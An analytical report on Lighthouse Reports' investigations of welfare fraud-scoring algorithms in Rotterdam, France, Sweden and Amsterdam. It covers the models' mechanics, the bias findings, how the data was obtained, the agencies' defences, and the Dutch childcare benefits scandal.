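# What Justin-Casimir Braun's welfare-algorithm reporting implies for public-sector AI accountability

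## The Rotterdam investigation and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Welfare agencies have to check that the people they pay are still entitled to the money, but few could afford to investigate everyone every year. Many now use a computer model to help choose whom to investigate. The model uses what the agency knows about each recipient to calculate a numerical risk score, and officials investigate the people with the highest scores. A recipient whose score is high enough is "flagged", which means that an investigation will follow, not that anyone has cut or refused a benefit.

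Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that publishes with partner outlets, has examined such models in a series called Suspicion Machines. The series opened on 6 March 2023 with stories about Rotterdam in the American magazine WIRED and the Dutch outlets Follow the Money, Vers Beton and VPRO Argos. The series index, *Suspicion Machines*, lists seven investigations, including work on the French, Spanish and Swedish systems and one investigation outside welfare, into a Dutch algorithm that scored visa applicants.

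Justin-Casimir Braun is a data journalist at Lighthouse. He previously worked with AlgorithmWatch, a German digital rights organisation, and with grassroots groups that documented abuses against migrants on the Balkan route, according to his Pulitzer Center contributor page, *Justin-Casimir Braun*. The findings are the work of a team. WIRED's story about the people Rotterdam investigated credits him with additional reporting, and at least one academic work cites the technical methodology with his name first.

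### How the model scored people

About 30,000 people in Rotterdam receive welfare. The consulting firm Accenture built the city's first scoring model, which went into use in 2017, and the city took over its development in 2018. The model used 315 inputs for each recipient. Some were facts, such as age, gender, neighbourhood and number of days at the current address, and others were caseworkers' opinions, including comments on the person's appearance. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) also lists the length of the person's last relationship, how often they had emailed the city and whether they played sports.

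The model learned from 12,707 past investigations, each labelled "yes fraud" or "no fraud". In its methodology for the Rotterdam work, Lighthouse Reports explains that "yes fraud" covered accidental as well as deliberate breaches of the rules. A high score therefore meant that someone resembled people who had broken a rule, perhaps by mistake.

The technique is called a gradient boosting machine, and its building block is the decision tree. A tree puts a recipient's data through a chain of up to nine questions ("Is your gender female?"), where each answer decides which question comes next, until the chain ends at a "leaf" that holds a number. Rotterdam's model had 500 trees. The training procedure built them one after another, fitting each new tree to the errors that the earlier ones had left. To score a person, the software adds up the 500 leaf values and rescales the sum to lie between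 0 and 1:

score(x) = g( t₁(x) + t₂(x) + … + t₅₀₀(x) )

Here x is the person's 315 inputs, each t is a tree and g is the rescaling.

Officials then ranked every recipient by score and worked from the top. Lighthouse says in one place that they investigated the top 10 percent, which would be 3,000 of the 30,000 recipients, and in another that they investigated roughly the top 1,000 a year. The likely explanation for the difference is that the city might not investigate the same person in consecutive years, so officials would have skipped many names near the top. The city also chose people through random samples, anonymous tips and "theme" investigations of whole groups, such as young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The Pulitzer Center's *This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (2023), a republication of the WIRED story, says the model selected no more than a third of the people investigated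 in any year.

The model's decision trees chain questions together, so a trait's effect on the score depends on the person's other traits. The WIRED story follows Pepita Ceelie, a 61-year-old recipient, as she enters her own details into a reconstruction of the model. The reconstruction starts from an imaginary average person with a score of 0.3483. Having no plan to find work raises the score to 0.4174, and twenty years in the same home lowers it to 0.3891. Living outside the centre brings it back above 0.4. Changing the gender from male to female raises it to 0.5123, and after she adds her son and her divorce, it ends at 0.643, which counts as high risk. For the average person in Lighthouse's tests, the same change of gender moved the score by about 0.02.

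### What the experiment found

Rotterdam gave the journalists the code and the model file and accidentally released training data, which let them run the model themselves. They used two tests to check whether it flagged some groups more than others.

The simpler one is statistical parity. Two groups are at parity if the model flags the same share of each:

P(d = 1 | G = 1) = P(d = 1 | G = 0)

where d = 1 means a high-risk score and G marks membership of the group. Lighthouse took the real records, counted as high risk any score in the top tenth of the training data, and compared the shares. A gap here need not come from the trait itself. Women might score higher than men only because the women in the data were younger.

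To separate the two, the team ran a controlled version, which requires equal shares among people who are alike in every other respect. They made two copies of the dataset, set everyone to male in the first and female in the second, left the other inputs unchanged, and scored both. Any difference between the two sets of scores must come from the changed trait. When inputs depended on one another, such as whether a person has children and how many, the team changed them together.

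Language had one of the largest effects. The same people were 2.22 times as likely to cross the high-risk threshold with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Around 20 of the 315 inputs measured some aspect of language, which can act as a proxy, or stand-in, for ethnic origin, a protected characteristic. Dutch skill is an imperfect proxy, since many American migrants speak no Dutch, but it is a better one among welfare recipients than in the general population. Nationally, people with a non-Western migration background make up 51 percent of those on municipal benefits, while people with a Western one make up only 9 percent. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has concluded that selecting people as high risk by language is indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. However, Turkish speakers, like Dutch speakers, were underrepresented in the high-risk group.

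The gender effect was smaller, with the model flagging women 1.25 times as often as men when nothing else differed. In the real records, the gap in average scores was about half as wide as in the controlled test, because other traits associated with being a woman lowered scores. Parents appeared in the high-risk group at almost 1.7 times their share of the data, but making everyone a parent of one child produced an over-representation of only 1.09. Most of the raw gap therefore came from things that accompany parenthood and raise scores, such as a past relationship. Age affected scores more than gender or parenthood did. Changing age alone could shift the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with young people at the high end.

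Lighthouse found the most striking disparity when it combined traits. It made one copy of the data in which everyone was a migrant mother and another in which everyone was a single Dutch man. The model flagged over 26 percent of the migrant mothers, more than five times the rate for the single Dutch men, which implies a rate of about 5 percent for the men. The journalists built the two profiles to be far apart, after seeing which traits raised scores. The five-fold difference therefore measures how far the model could separate people, and gives little indication of the gap between typical recipients.

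The training data also underrepresented young people. People under 27 were about 6.9 percent of Rotterdam's recipients, so a representative set of past cases would have included about 880 of them, but the training data had only 52. Age mattered more to the score than any other input, yet for young people its effect was based on a few dozen files. If caseworkers had opened those files because of tips or a theme investigation, the model would have attributed the effects of that selection to youth itself. Past investigations are also poor training data more generally. About half of the people in the training data were labeled "yes fraud", compared with some 21 percent when the city picked recipients at random.

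None of this shows whether the model was wrong about anyone. An agency could reply that a risk model should score groups differently if they break the rules at different rates, and Lighthouse concedes the point. To answer that argument, the team needed data on what investigators found in each case, which the city withheld on privacy grounds. One counter-argument is that recorded rates of rule-breaking partly reflect where investigators had looked before. That is a good reason to distrust the labels, but it doesn't replace the missing outcome data. Smaller technical worries are that some of the altered records describe unlikely people, such as a parent over 60 with a young child, and that scores run higher in the training data than in the city at large. A rerun on synthetic data gave mostly similar results.

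Lighthouse wrote without qualification in its launch article that the system discriminates by ethnicity, age, gender and parenthood. The claim is well supported in the sense that these traits, or proxies for them, raised people's scores, but the evidence does not prove that the model made more mistakes about some groups than about others.

### The city had already stopped

Rotterdam suspended the model in mid-2021, more than a year and a half before the series began. The decision came after the Rotterdam Court of Audit, the city's external auditor, reported earlier that year that residents had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them and that some of its data could produce biased results. The city says its own tests had also found bias. It changed the selection of variables four times, failed to remove the bias, and gave up. By March 2023 it was choosing people for investigation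 at random while it worked on a replacement.

Some later accounts wrongly credit the press with ending Rotterdam's use of the algorithm. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) states that the city discontinued it in 2023 after the Lighthouse investigation, but the paper's own table of Dutch systems lists it as in use from 2018 to 2021. The error matters for understanding what makes a government stop using such a system, because the credit belongs to a public auditor and the city's own staff. The journalists contributed a detailed public account of how the model treated people, published after the city had stopped using it.

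### The childcare benefits scandal

Lighthouse chose which traits to examine partly with the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, or *toeslagenaffaire*, in mind. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of daycare. For years it wrongly treated thousands of them as cheats, stopped their allowance and demanded back what it had already paid. WIRED puts the number at more than 20,000 families and reports that the results included forced evictions, broken homes and financial ruin. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

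The compensation rules give a fair idea of what officials did. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament of 3 July, state secretary Sandra Palmen sets out five practices that can establish that the authority acted with bias against an individual parent:

- It stopped the allowance without assessing the individual case.
- It demanded too wide a range of documents.
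- It put the parent through a "zero tolerance" investigation.
- It saw that information was missing and did not ask for it.
- It refused or reduced the allowance over the slightest irregularity.

All five are things officials did, or failed to do, after a parent had come to their attention, and none involves a risk score. Hart van Nederland's *Doorbraak voor toeslagenouders* (2026) describes a couple from Nijverdal who had to repay tens of thousands of euros and sank deep into debt. In September 2026 an independent examination found that the affair had psychologically harmed the parents and their children. Their lawyer called it the first such finding in a civil case.

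The authority used machine learning as one of its methods for picking parents to investigate, and abandoned the model after the scandal came to light. The Dutch Data Protection Authority criticised the use of inputs such as income and whether the claimant was a Dutch national. Lighthouse describes the extent of the model's role in the scandal as unclear in its methodology, while WIRED, in its story from the same project, calls the affair "a nationwide machine learning scandal". The methodology is the safer source to rely on. Prejudice could also do harm without a model. Van Schie and colleagues connect the affair with a separate tax authority system called FSV, which held entries on nationality, "non-western appearance" and donations to mosques.

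Compensation has been slow and expensive. By the end of 2025, 69,577 people had applied and the state had recognised 43,753 parents as victims, according to the finance ministry's progress report, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (Ministerie van Financiën, 2026). The victim count is about twice WIRED's figure, but it covers a wider group, since parents can qualify without having been accused of fraud. Each recognised parent receives at least €30,000, and the average is about €40,400. The government puts the total at over €1.7 billion by the end of 2025, with about 60 percent of victims receiving the minimum, in written answers on the Dutch senate's website (Eerste Kamer, 2026).

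Parents with greater losses can claim for additional damage, but these claims are being settled too slowly. Palmen counted more than 20,000 of them on 1 June 2026 and expected the total to reach about 26,000. The government wants to settle them all by the end of 2027. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026) reports that the foundation handling most of the claims was closing about 300 a month in September and needs to close at least 675. Dagblad010's *Geïrriteerde Kamer wil concrete actie sneller toeslagenherstel* (2026) reports that by mid-October the government was expected to miss its target, and that Palmen told parliament a year's delay would cost around €200 million.

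People also dispute who counts as a victim. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 of the compensated parents were not really victims, a story NL Times covered in English in *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Palmen rejects this as incorrect and incomplete. She argues that old mailing records can prove that the authority sent a standard letter, but not whether or how the parent answered. She also refuses to reopen the assessments, so nobody is likely to settle the number soon.

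The courts are widening the state's liability. The court in The Hague held the state liable for damage suffered by the children of one affected parent, in a case the children brought. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag* (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026), a set of parliamentary questions dated 3 December 2026, cites the judgment.

### How far the comparison holds

Rotterdam and the tax authority both scored people without their knowledge. In Rotterdam, the auditors found that residents could not find out whether the model had flagged them, and a recipient whom WIRED calls Oran learned his scores only after demanding his file and waiting five months. In both cases, origin influenced who was selected, through language skills in Rotterdam and more directly through nationality at the tax authority. People in both cases also lacked explanations. Tamilla Abdul-Aliyeva of Amnesty International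 in the Netherlands wants agencies to tell people when an algorithm has led to an investigation and what criteria it used. In some of the childcare cases, the benefits service cannot prove that the tax authority wrote to the parents before cutting their allowance to zero.

The two cases differ in the harm they caused. Rotterdam's investigations could be frightening and costly. Imane, a mother of three, lost her benefits for a month in 2019 and said it took her two years to recover. Ceelie had to explain a €150 birthday present from her brother during an inquiry that lasted more than five months and found nothing wrong. Lighthouse Reports' earlier page, *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm*, records thousands of investigations prompted by high scores and hundreds of terminated benefits. Some of those terminations may have been correct under the rules. Even if every one was wrong, hundreds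 of cases in one city are far fewer than the childcare scandal's 43,753 recognised victims, and the reporting documents no wave of evictions in Rotterdam. The childcare scandal also affected family life more deeply than Rotterdam's reported cases did. A government letter of 25 September 2026 about victims' children whom the authorities had removed from home, online as 1848.nl's *Voortgang Uithuisplaatsingen Kinderopvangtoeslagaffaire (UHP KOT)* (2026), places the wrongful demands for repayment first in an accumulation of state interventions.

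Selection was also a separate step from punishment in Rotterdam, at least on paper. Annemarie de Rotte, who directs the city's income department, says human consultants always assessed the people the model had flagged and made the final decision on their benefits. That review offers some protection against a bad score but much less against harsh rules. The childcare scandal is the more useful precedent for harsh rules, because most of what Palmen's five criteria describe could happen to a parent regardless of how the authority had identified them.

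Rotterdam asked Oran, a benefits recipient, to document a monthly loan from a relative. He did, and investigators pursued him for fraud anyway. The city set out to withhold €6,000 from his benefits, but after two appeals he cleared his name in June 2021 and got the money back. He says he thought a lot about suicide. Officials had selected him as part of a group of single men, not through the model, although his risk score was in the top 15 percent.

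## Getting access to government models

Lighthouse Reports could test Rotterdam's model only because the city had handed it over, and by March 2023 no other city among the dozens the team contacted had done the same. The reporters relied mainly on freedom-of-information requests, which are legal demands for a public body to disclose documents or data. Lighthouse counts more than 100 requests across a dozen countries, but Pulitzer Center's *How We Did It* (2023), a first-hand account of the work, puts the number of countries at eight.

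The team usually began by asking an agency's press office whether the agency used machine learning and what kinds of data went in. If the answers suggested resistance, the reporters requested technical documents first and left code and data for later, because an agency can easily stall a broad request. In their experience, manuals and privacy assessments were easy to get, code and model files were hard, and training data was hardest. The transparency group Access Info quotes Gabriel Geiger of Lighthouse as saying the team went to court, complained to ombudsmen and waited more than a year for access.

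### Rotterdam

Rotterdam cooperated from the first request, releasing its source code, the list of variables, evaluations of the model's performance and the handbook its data scientists used. But the code was for training the model, and the city did not include the model file, which stores the 500 decision trees that training produces and can be run to generate scores. Without that file, the reporters could read how the city had built its model but could not score anyone.

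Getting the file took a year. The city argued that fraudsters would use it to game the system, and the reporters appealed. During negotiations, the city agreed at one point to create synthetic data, from which the team could have trained a similar model. At another, it agreed to let the reporters into its "basement" to run tests on the real data, on a computer with no network connection, and leave with only totals. Both times it backed out late. When the city didn't respond, the reporters filed new requests, which brought in a few more documents.

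An independent committee heard the appeal in September 2022. The subject was new to everyone involved, and the chairwoman asked whether the city could send her the machine learning model as a PDF. Days later the city agreed to hand over the file. Lighthouse's launch article attributes this to the prospect of court action, while the Pulitzer Center account emphasizes the side negotiations, without which the team believes it would never have got the file. Both probably mattered. Because the city released the file by agreement, journalists in other cities have little to cite as precedent.

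The reporters got the training data by accident. The city refused to release it on privacy grounds and instead sent an HTML file of histograms showing how the values of each variable were distributed. When the reporters inspected the file's code, they found real rows of data, which held no names, phone numbers or postcodes. According to Lighthouse Reports, the team moved the data to a secure location, restricted access, and consulted privacy experts and media freedom lawyers. It decided to use the data and delete it after publication, relying on the exemptions for journalism in European data protection law. The city confirmed the mistake and reported it to its privacy officer.

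That seems a defensible way to handle a leak, though 315 details about one welfare recipient could identify the person even without a name. The experiment didn't strictly need real records, since the model could also score synthetic ones, but they made the results more robust and showed how actual recipients had scored.

### France

French law lets anyone request a public body's source code unless a protected secret prevents its release. In practice the right is weak. In *L’ineffectivité du droit d’accès à l’information sur les algorithmes*, Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) tested it with requests about 14 public and private algorithms. Only six requests received a substantive answer. Only one answer was positive, from the employment agency Pôle emploi, which released the code that prioritises jobseekers' emails. The researchers also looked for court judgments on access to source code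 and found two relevant ones in just over two years.

Requests to the Caisse nationale des allocations familiales (CNAF), the family benefits agency, went somewhat better. CNAF scores more than 13 million households. La Quadrature du Net (2022), a digital rights group, asked CNAF for the statistical tables of every model it had used and the names of any companies that had helped build them. In late 2022, the group and its ally Changer de Cap persuaded the national commission on access to documents that CNAF should release the code of its earlier models.

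Le Monde made its own request in June 2023 and received the full code of the models used from 2010 to 2014 and from 2014 to 2020. In the code of the model then in use, CNAF had replaced most variable names with labels such as "variable_1". Ten names were still visible, and it is unclear whether CNAF meant to leave them in. Lighthouse Reports' *How We Investigated France's Mass Profiling Machine* sets out the joint analysis. Braun is one of its five authors, according to the exhibit list in La Quadrature du Net's court filing *Mémoire en observations* (2026).

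The reporters did not need a separate model file in France. CNAF's models use logistic regression, in which each possible answer has a fixed weight, and the weights were in the code. The software adds up a household's weights to get a sum s and converts it into a risk score between 0 and 1:

risk score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A sum of zero gives a score of 0.5. With the weights, the reporters could score any household they described, but they could not tell how common such a household was because they had no records of real recipients. Some traits may also offset each other. For example, having a child between 12 and 18 raised the score, but parents of such children are often over 34, and being over 34 lowered it.

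CNAF kept refusing to release the code of the model it was using until it replaced that model. On 15 January 2026 it published the new model's code online, a first for the agency. The release did not include the old model, which had helped choose households for checks since late 2019. La Quadrature du Net requested the old model's code on 28 January and had received nothing when it filed its brief two days later, but two days is too short a wait to count as a refusal. In the brief, it also complains that CNAF was still arguing in court to keep its code secret five days after publishing the new version.

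### Sweden

Sweden has one of the world's oldest freedom-of-information laws, but its Social Insurance Agency was by far the least open body the team dealt with. The agency rejected Lighthouse's first request in October 2021. Lighthouse Reports' *Behind a veil of secrecy, the social security agency deploys discriminatory algorithms* (2024) recounts how the reporters sent dozens more over the next three years and went to court twice. Nearly every request failed. The agency would not disclose how many people its models had flagged, or whether it had trained the models on random samples. One senior official wrote "let's hope we are done with him!", apparently forgetting that a reporter was copied in.

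The reporters then asked for figures they knew the agency had already published in its annual reports. The agency refused, claiming the figures were confidential.

The agency had refused to give the reporters the dataset, but they asked its supervisory body, ISF, and got it. ISF had used the data in a 2018 report on one of the models. According to Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine*, the dataset covers 6,129 people whom the agency investigated in 2017 over a benefit for parents of sick children, and it records whether each application contained a mistake. The model had selected 5,082 of them, and the agency had picked the other 1,047 at random.

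ISF supplied the data in five versions, each broken down by a single characteristic such as gender or income, and nobody can link the versions. The reporters could therefore compare women with men, but not women born abroad with women born in Sweden. The cases were also seven years old by the time the story appeared in November 2024.

### Amsterdam

Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for material on Smart Check, a model the city was developing to select welfare applications for investigation. Its article *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* dates the request to January 2023 in one passage and to spring 2023 in another. The team was surprised when the city complied at once. After reading the documents, the reporters concluded that Amsterdam was forthcoming because it had worked hard to make the model fair and had less to hide.

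Data protection law still prevented the city from sharing applicants' records. So the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them on its own data and sent back the totals as confusion matrices, tables that count how many people in a group the model flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, left alone correctly and left alone wrongly. The city supplied these for eight demographic splits, such as gender and Dutch citizenship, and for several stages of the model's development.

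### What each disclosure allowed

| Case | Code | Model file | Training data | Outcome data | Questions the reporters could answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | Yes | Yes | Yes, by accident | None by group | Which traits raise a score? Whom does the model flag? |
| France (2023) | Two old models in full, the current one redacted | Not needed, as the code held the weights | No | National totals only | What kinds of household would the model flag? |
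| Sweden | No | No | No | 6,129 cases, by group | Whom does the model flag, and whom wrongly? |
| Amsterdam | Yes | The city ran it | Totals by group | Totals by group | Whom does the model flag, whom wrongly, and how do design changes alter that? |

Reporters who obtain a model without outcome data can see whom the agency flags, but not whom it flags wrongly. In France, they knew that 35 percent of flagged households had to repay something, but not whether the figure was lower for single parents. In Sweden, they could count the women who were wrongly flagged, but could not say which inputs had caused the model to flag them.

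It also matters whom the outcome data covers. Write FP for the people in a group whom the model flags wrongly, TP for those it flags correctly, and TN for those it correctly leaves alone. Two common measures of error are then:

false discovery rate = FP / (FP + TP)

false positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)

The false discovery rate is the share of flagged people whose cases turn out to have nothing wrong. An agency can calculate it from its own investigations. The false positive rate is the share of people with nothing wrong who get flagged, and calculating it requires information about people the model didn't flag. Sweden's 1,047 random cases were valuable for this because they show how common mistakes are among applicants in general.

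### The arguments for secrecy

Agencies mostly argued that claimants would use details of the models to game the system. Rotterdam made this argument, and according to the Pulitzer Center account, so did the authorities in every other country the team had approached. The account calls the argument "completely baseless" for the models Lighthouse investigated, because people cannot change most of the inputs. In Rotterdam, the most influential input was age, which claimants cannot change.

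That is right about age and gender, but "completely baseless" goes too far. The French model used from 2014 to 2020 counted the months since a recipient last emailed CNAF. An email within the past two months lowered the score, a gap of three to four months raised it, and at five months it fell again. Lighthouse Reports shows that this alone could push someone with a score of 0.52 over the threshold of about 0.6. A recipient who knew the rule could stay under the threshold by emailing every few weeks. But an input that anyone can neutralise with an email is poor evidence of a wrong payment, and an agency could withhold a few such inputs and release the rest.

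Gaming a model also takes intent. CNAF's technical note on its new model, *Présentation détaillée du « Datamining données entrantes » 2026* (2026), reports that only 7 percent of the checks the agency's model prompted in 2024 ended in a finding of fraud. People who do not know they have made a mistake have no reason to study the model. An agency may still care most about the 7 percent, but that cannot justify the Swedish agency's withholding of fairness results for characteristics outside people's control. The Swedish agency never explained how those results would help anyone evade an investigation. Anders Viseth, who oversees its fraud algorithms, answered "I don't think we need to be" when asked whether the agency should be more transparent.

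Privacy is a better argument, but it applies only to training data and outcome data, which describe real people, and not to a list of variables and weights. Amsterdam's method protects applicants and still lets outsiders check for errors by group. However, outsiders have to trust the city, which could have sent incorrect or even invented numbers. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of that, and the totals largely matched the city's unpublished internal reports. But the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results, and the differences were too big to be rounding errors. Lighthouse suggests that this kind of remote access could become a template. The basement access that Rotterdam offered and then withdrew would have been stronger, because the reporters would have run the tests themselves.

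Trade secrecy seems to have mattered little in these four cases. Rotterdam released its model even though Accenture had built the first version. Trade secrecy is a bigger obstacle in the United States, Feathers reports in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, asked American agencies about a commercial fraud-scoring product called Fraudcaster. Some sent their contracts, which required the vendor to deliver validation tests. When the group asked for the test results, the agencies resisted or called them proprietary. A public body that pays for a test could insist on a contract that lets it publish the result.

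### Publishing without a request

Even successful requests are slow. Feathers points out that the public got a full picture of Rotterdam's model six years after the city began using it, when the city had already stopped. An agency could publish the same information itself much sooner.

The Dutch government runs an online register where public bodies describe their algorithms. Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, titled *Researchworthiness* in the site's automatic English translation, covers the model's purpose, its 15 data points and the registers they come from, the human checks that follow, and the impact assessments. Residents could learn from it that the system existed and roughly what data it used, which welfare recipients in Rotterdam could not. The entry contains no weights or test results. It lists the model as out of use since September 2023, but the text, last changed in September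 2025, still presents the model as better than staff at picking cases and fairer to almost all groups. The pilot contradicted those claims, and the entry doesn't include its results.

CNAF's release goes much further. The press kit, *Transparence et garanties éthiques autour de l’algorithme d’appui aux contrôles des CAF* (2026), explains that the agency left out nationality, gender and address, along with behavioural data such as logins and contacts. Anyone can work out the effects of the remaining variables from the published weights. The technical note gives these as odds ratios, which multiply the odds that a household has a large, long-running overpayment. In the version for periods when income declarations are pre-filled, having a child over 19 multiplies the odds by 2.1, and receiving more than €1,400 a month in benefits, rather than under €200, multiplies them by 2.9. Together, the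 two multiply the odds by about six.

CNAF even published a rule that a cheat could use to evade its model. The odds rise 2.9-fold for people who make unverified downward corrections to their pre-filled income, averaging more than €150 a month, in at least two quarterly declarations. Someone could now keep each correction just below that threshold. The agency evidently judged this risk acceptable, which weakens its earlier case for secrecy.

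Critics of the model welcomed the release, but La Quadrature du Net (2026) objected that "transparency alone is not enough", because code does not show whom a model singles out in practice. For example, CNAF's *Réunion du 4 novembre 2025 d’un groupe de travail du comité d’éthique* (2025), the minutes of a meeting on the model's biases, reports that single-parent families account for 40 to 43 percent of the top 5 percent of scores, depending on the version. The error rates in the same minutes imply that these families are only about 16 percent of recipient households. Someone reading only the code might conclude that the model is neutral towards single parents, because almost all of them fall into a category with an odds ratio of 1, which leaves the score unchanged.

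Part of that gap reflects a real difference, since 31 percent of single-parent files contain a long-running overpayment, compared with 18 percent of all files. But nobody could have found these figures in the code. The 18 percent comes from CNAF's checks on a random sample of files. The shares of top scores and the internal study the critics rely on most both come from running the model on real households. CNAF had given that study to its ethics committee, which includes some of the critics.

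The working group had advised CNAF to publish widely on the model's effects as well as its contents. CNAF describes its analysis of over-represented groups in the technical note and concludes that the model is justified, but it does not give the figures by group. It accepts that a full evaluation needs data from real use, because inspectors can depart from the ranking. It plans to measure which groups inspectors check and has promised to share the results with the ethics committee.

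A particular person cannot learn from any of this that a score led to their investigation. French agencies have a separate duty to inform people about algorithmic processing, but the Défenseur des droits (2026), the national rights ombudsman, found that they had met it late and, in some branches of the welfare system, only partly.

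## How officials answered the findings

### Rotterdam largely agreed

Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that the findings of bias were valid overall and that it had reached similar conclusions through its own testing. It accepted that no version of the model could be completely free of bias, and that Dutch language skill was an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, although it pointed out that some Dutch-born residents also have poor literacy. But it defended the checks themselves. Recipients have to report changes in their household or finances, and the city argued that the later it discovers a change, the worse the outcome is for the recipient.

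Rotterdam's claim that it tested for bias is hard to reconcile with its confirmation that nobody had used the bias-checking script in its code. The script checks whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status are over-represented in the top tenth of scores, but the handbook for the city's data scientists doesn't mention it. The city may have tested for bias in some other way. But Lighthouse's account gives no dates for those tests, so it is unclear whether the city looked for bias throughout the model's use or only after its auditors complained.

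### "A human makes the final decision"

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency did not contest the analysis of its model but argued that the results showed no harm, because a human investigator always makes the final decision. "The selections we make, we do not consider them to be a disadvantage," Anders Viseth said, as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Swedish authorities urged to discontinue AI welfare system*. A spokesperson added that the system flags applications, not individuals, that a flag does not automatically trigger an investigation, and that anyone entitled to a benefit will receive it.

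The agency delays payments while it investigates, and Lighthouse Reports (2024) describes parents who could not cover essentials. Investigators can go through an applicant's social media, get data from schools and banks, and interview neighbours. According to Computer Weekly, applicants with the highest scores go to a department that handles suspected criminal intent, while those with lower scores go to ordinary caseworkers. The score therefore affects how the agency treats someone before any human has found a problem.

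The agency had also written a procedure for checking that its models treat groups equally. It would have little reason to do this if selection disadvantaged nobody. When asked why it had written the procedure, the agency replied that this was "appropriate".

Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city of Amsterdam, took a different view. He says in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) that more than half of the city's investigations of applications find no wrongdoing, and that in those cases the city may have "wrongly harassed people". Human review can prevent a bad score from leading to a wrongful refusal, but the applicant still goes through the investigation.

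France's CNAF makes the slightly different argument that humans also decide whom to check. Its evidence is that inspectors had not checked 37 percent of the files with scores of 0.9 or more within 12 months, according to the minutes of its working group on bias. This is weak evidence of independent judgement. CNAF requires 12 or 18 months between checks prompted by the model, so inspectors may have skipped many of those files because they had checked them recently. According to the same minutes, inspectors check almost all of the top 1 percent.

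### "It beats random selection"

The Swedish agency also defended its models as more accurate than random selection. For comparison, Rotterdam's internal evaluation found the city's model 50 percent more accurate than random selection, and random checks found some breach of the rules in about 21 percent of cases. Multiplying 21 by 1.5 suggests that roughly 31 in every 100 flagged people had broken a rule.

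That figure is an inference based on two assumptions, that "accurate" refers to the share of investigations that find something and that the city compared the model with random checks of ordinary recipients. If the figure is right, 1,000 investigations using the model would find about 100 more cases than random checks would, but would also send investigators to nearly 700 people who had done nothing wrong.

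Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the evidence for Lighthouse Reports, called the model's performance "essentially random guessing". She was looking at its ROC curve, a graph that shows, for every possible threshold, what share of rule-breakers the model catches and what share of others it wrongly flags. Random selection produces a diagonal line, and Rotterdam's curve was only slightly above it. This is compatible with the city's 50 percent figure, because the curve covers the ranking of everyone, while the city mostly acted on the people ranked highest, where even a poor model can do noticeably better than chance. If the city's figure is right, Mitchell's phrase is too strong, but the gain is small for a system that needed 315 pieces of information about each person.

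CNAF has a better case. Its model's checks led to a repayment 35 percent of the time, compared with about 15 percent for random checks in 2016 and 2017, according to an agency document cited by Lighthouse Reports. The model's advantage was probably smaller than that comparison suggests, because mistakes have become more common since then. In the random checks of 2022 and 2023, 18 percent of files contained a large, long-running overpayment, not counting smaller ones.

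### "Some groups make more mistakes"

Fadila Khattabi, the French minister for disabled people, responded for the government in parliament in December 2023, after Le Monde and Lighthouse published their findings. She said the family benefit offices pay more kinds of support to people who are poor or in difficulty, so it is "logical" that these people are over-represented among cases at risk of error. The exchange is in the Assemblée nationale's *Contrôles des caisses d’allocations familiales*.

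The Swedish outcome data can be used to test the argument. Lighthouse Reports used the randomly chosen cases from 2017 to estimate how often each group makes mistakes, and compared those estimates with the cases the model had chosen.

| Comparison | Likelihood that the model selects them | Likelihood that it wrongly flags those with no mistake | Precision (share of flags that were correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
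| Women against men | More than 1.5 times | More than 1.7 times | Lower: 1.08 times higher for men |
| Foreign against Swedish background | Close to 2.5 times | 2.4 times | 1.20 times higher |
| No degree against degree | 3.31 times | More than 3 times | 1.19 times higher |
| Below against above median income | 2.97 times | More than 3 times | 1.09 times higher |

The argument fails for women. The random cases show that women make no more mistakes than men, yet the model selected women more often and was wrong about them more often.

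The evidence on people of foreign background is more favourable to the agency. When the model flagged them, it was right more often than when it flagged people of Swedish background, which suggests it was not flagging them on weak grounds. The same is true of people without degrees and people on low incomes. Lighthouse objects that all these groups made up a larger share of the people flagged than of the people who make mistakes. That is a burden on them, but it can happen even when the scores are accurate, because a model that flags only the highest risks will flag disproportionately many people from any group whose average risk is somewhat higher.

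Lighthouse assumed that the model had scored all 977,730 applicants that year. If so, it selected only about one in 200, and most people in a group with three times that risk would still not have been selected.

The model would also have passed the agency's own fairness test, which works in steps:

1. The agency compares a group's share of the random sample with its share of the people the model selected. The group fails if its share has doubled or halved, or has moved by more than 30 percentage points. If it passes, the agency stops there.
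2. For a group that fails, the agency compares its share of the people selected with its share of the correct flags. A difference of more than 10 points is another failure.
3. A unit in the legal department then decides whether the agency can use the model anyway.

The reporters ran the 2017 data through the first two steps. Only people with higher education failed the first, because their share had halved, and every group passed the second. Lighthouse considers the test far too lenient. Men made up 44 percent of the random sample, so their share of those selected could fall almost to 22 percent before they failed the test. By then the model would be selecting about 3.5 women for every man. A group that passes the first step never reaches the second, so the agency would not check whether the model is less accurate for it. The test also doesn't cover combinations such as women born abroad.

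The second step also could not detect a disproportionate number of mistaken flags in a group that makes up 8 percent of the people selected. Even if every flag on a member of that group was a mistake, its share of the correct flags would be only 8 points lower than its share of the people selected.

The findings describe how a model worked in 2017, and the agency has since withdrawn that model. The agency refused the reporters' request for newer data. It confirmed that it uses the fairness test but would not say how often or share any results.

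### "Fraud is widespread"

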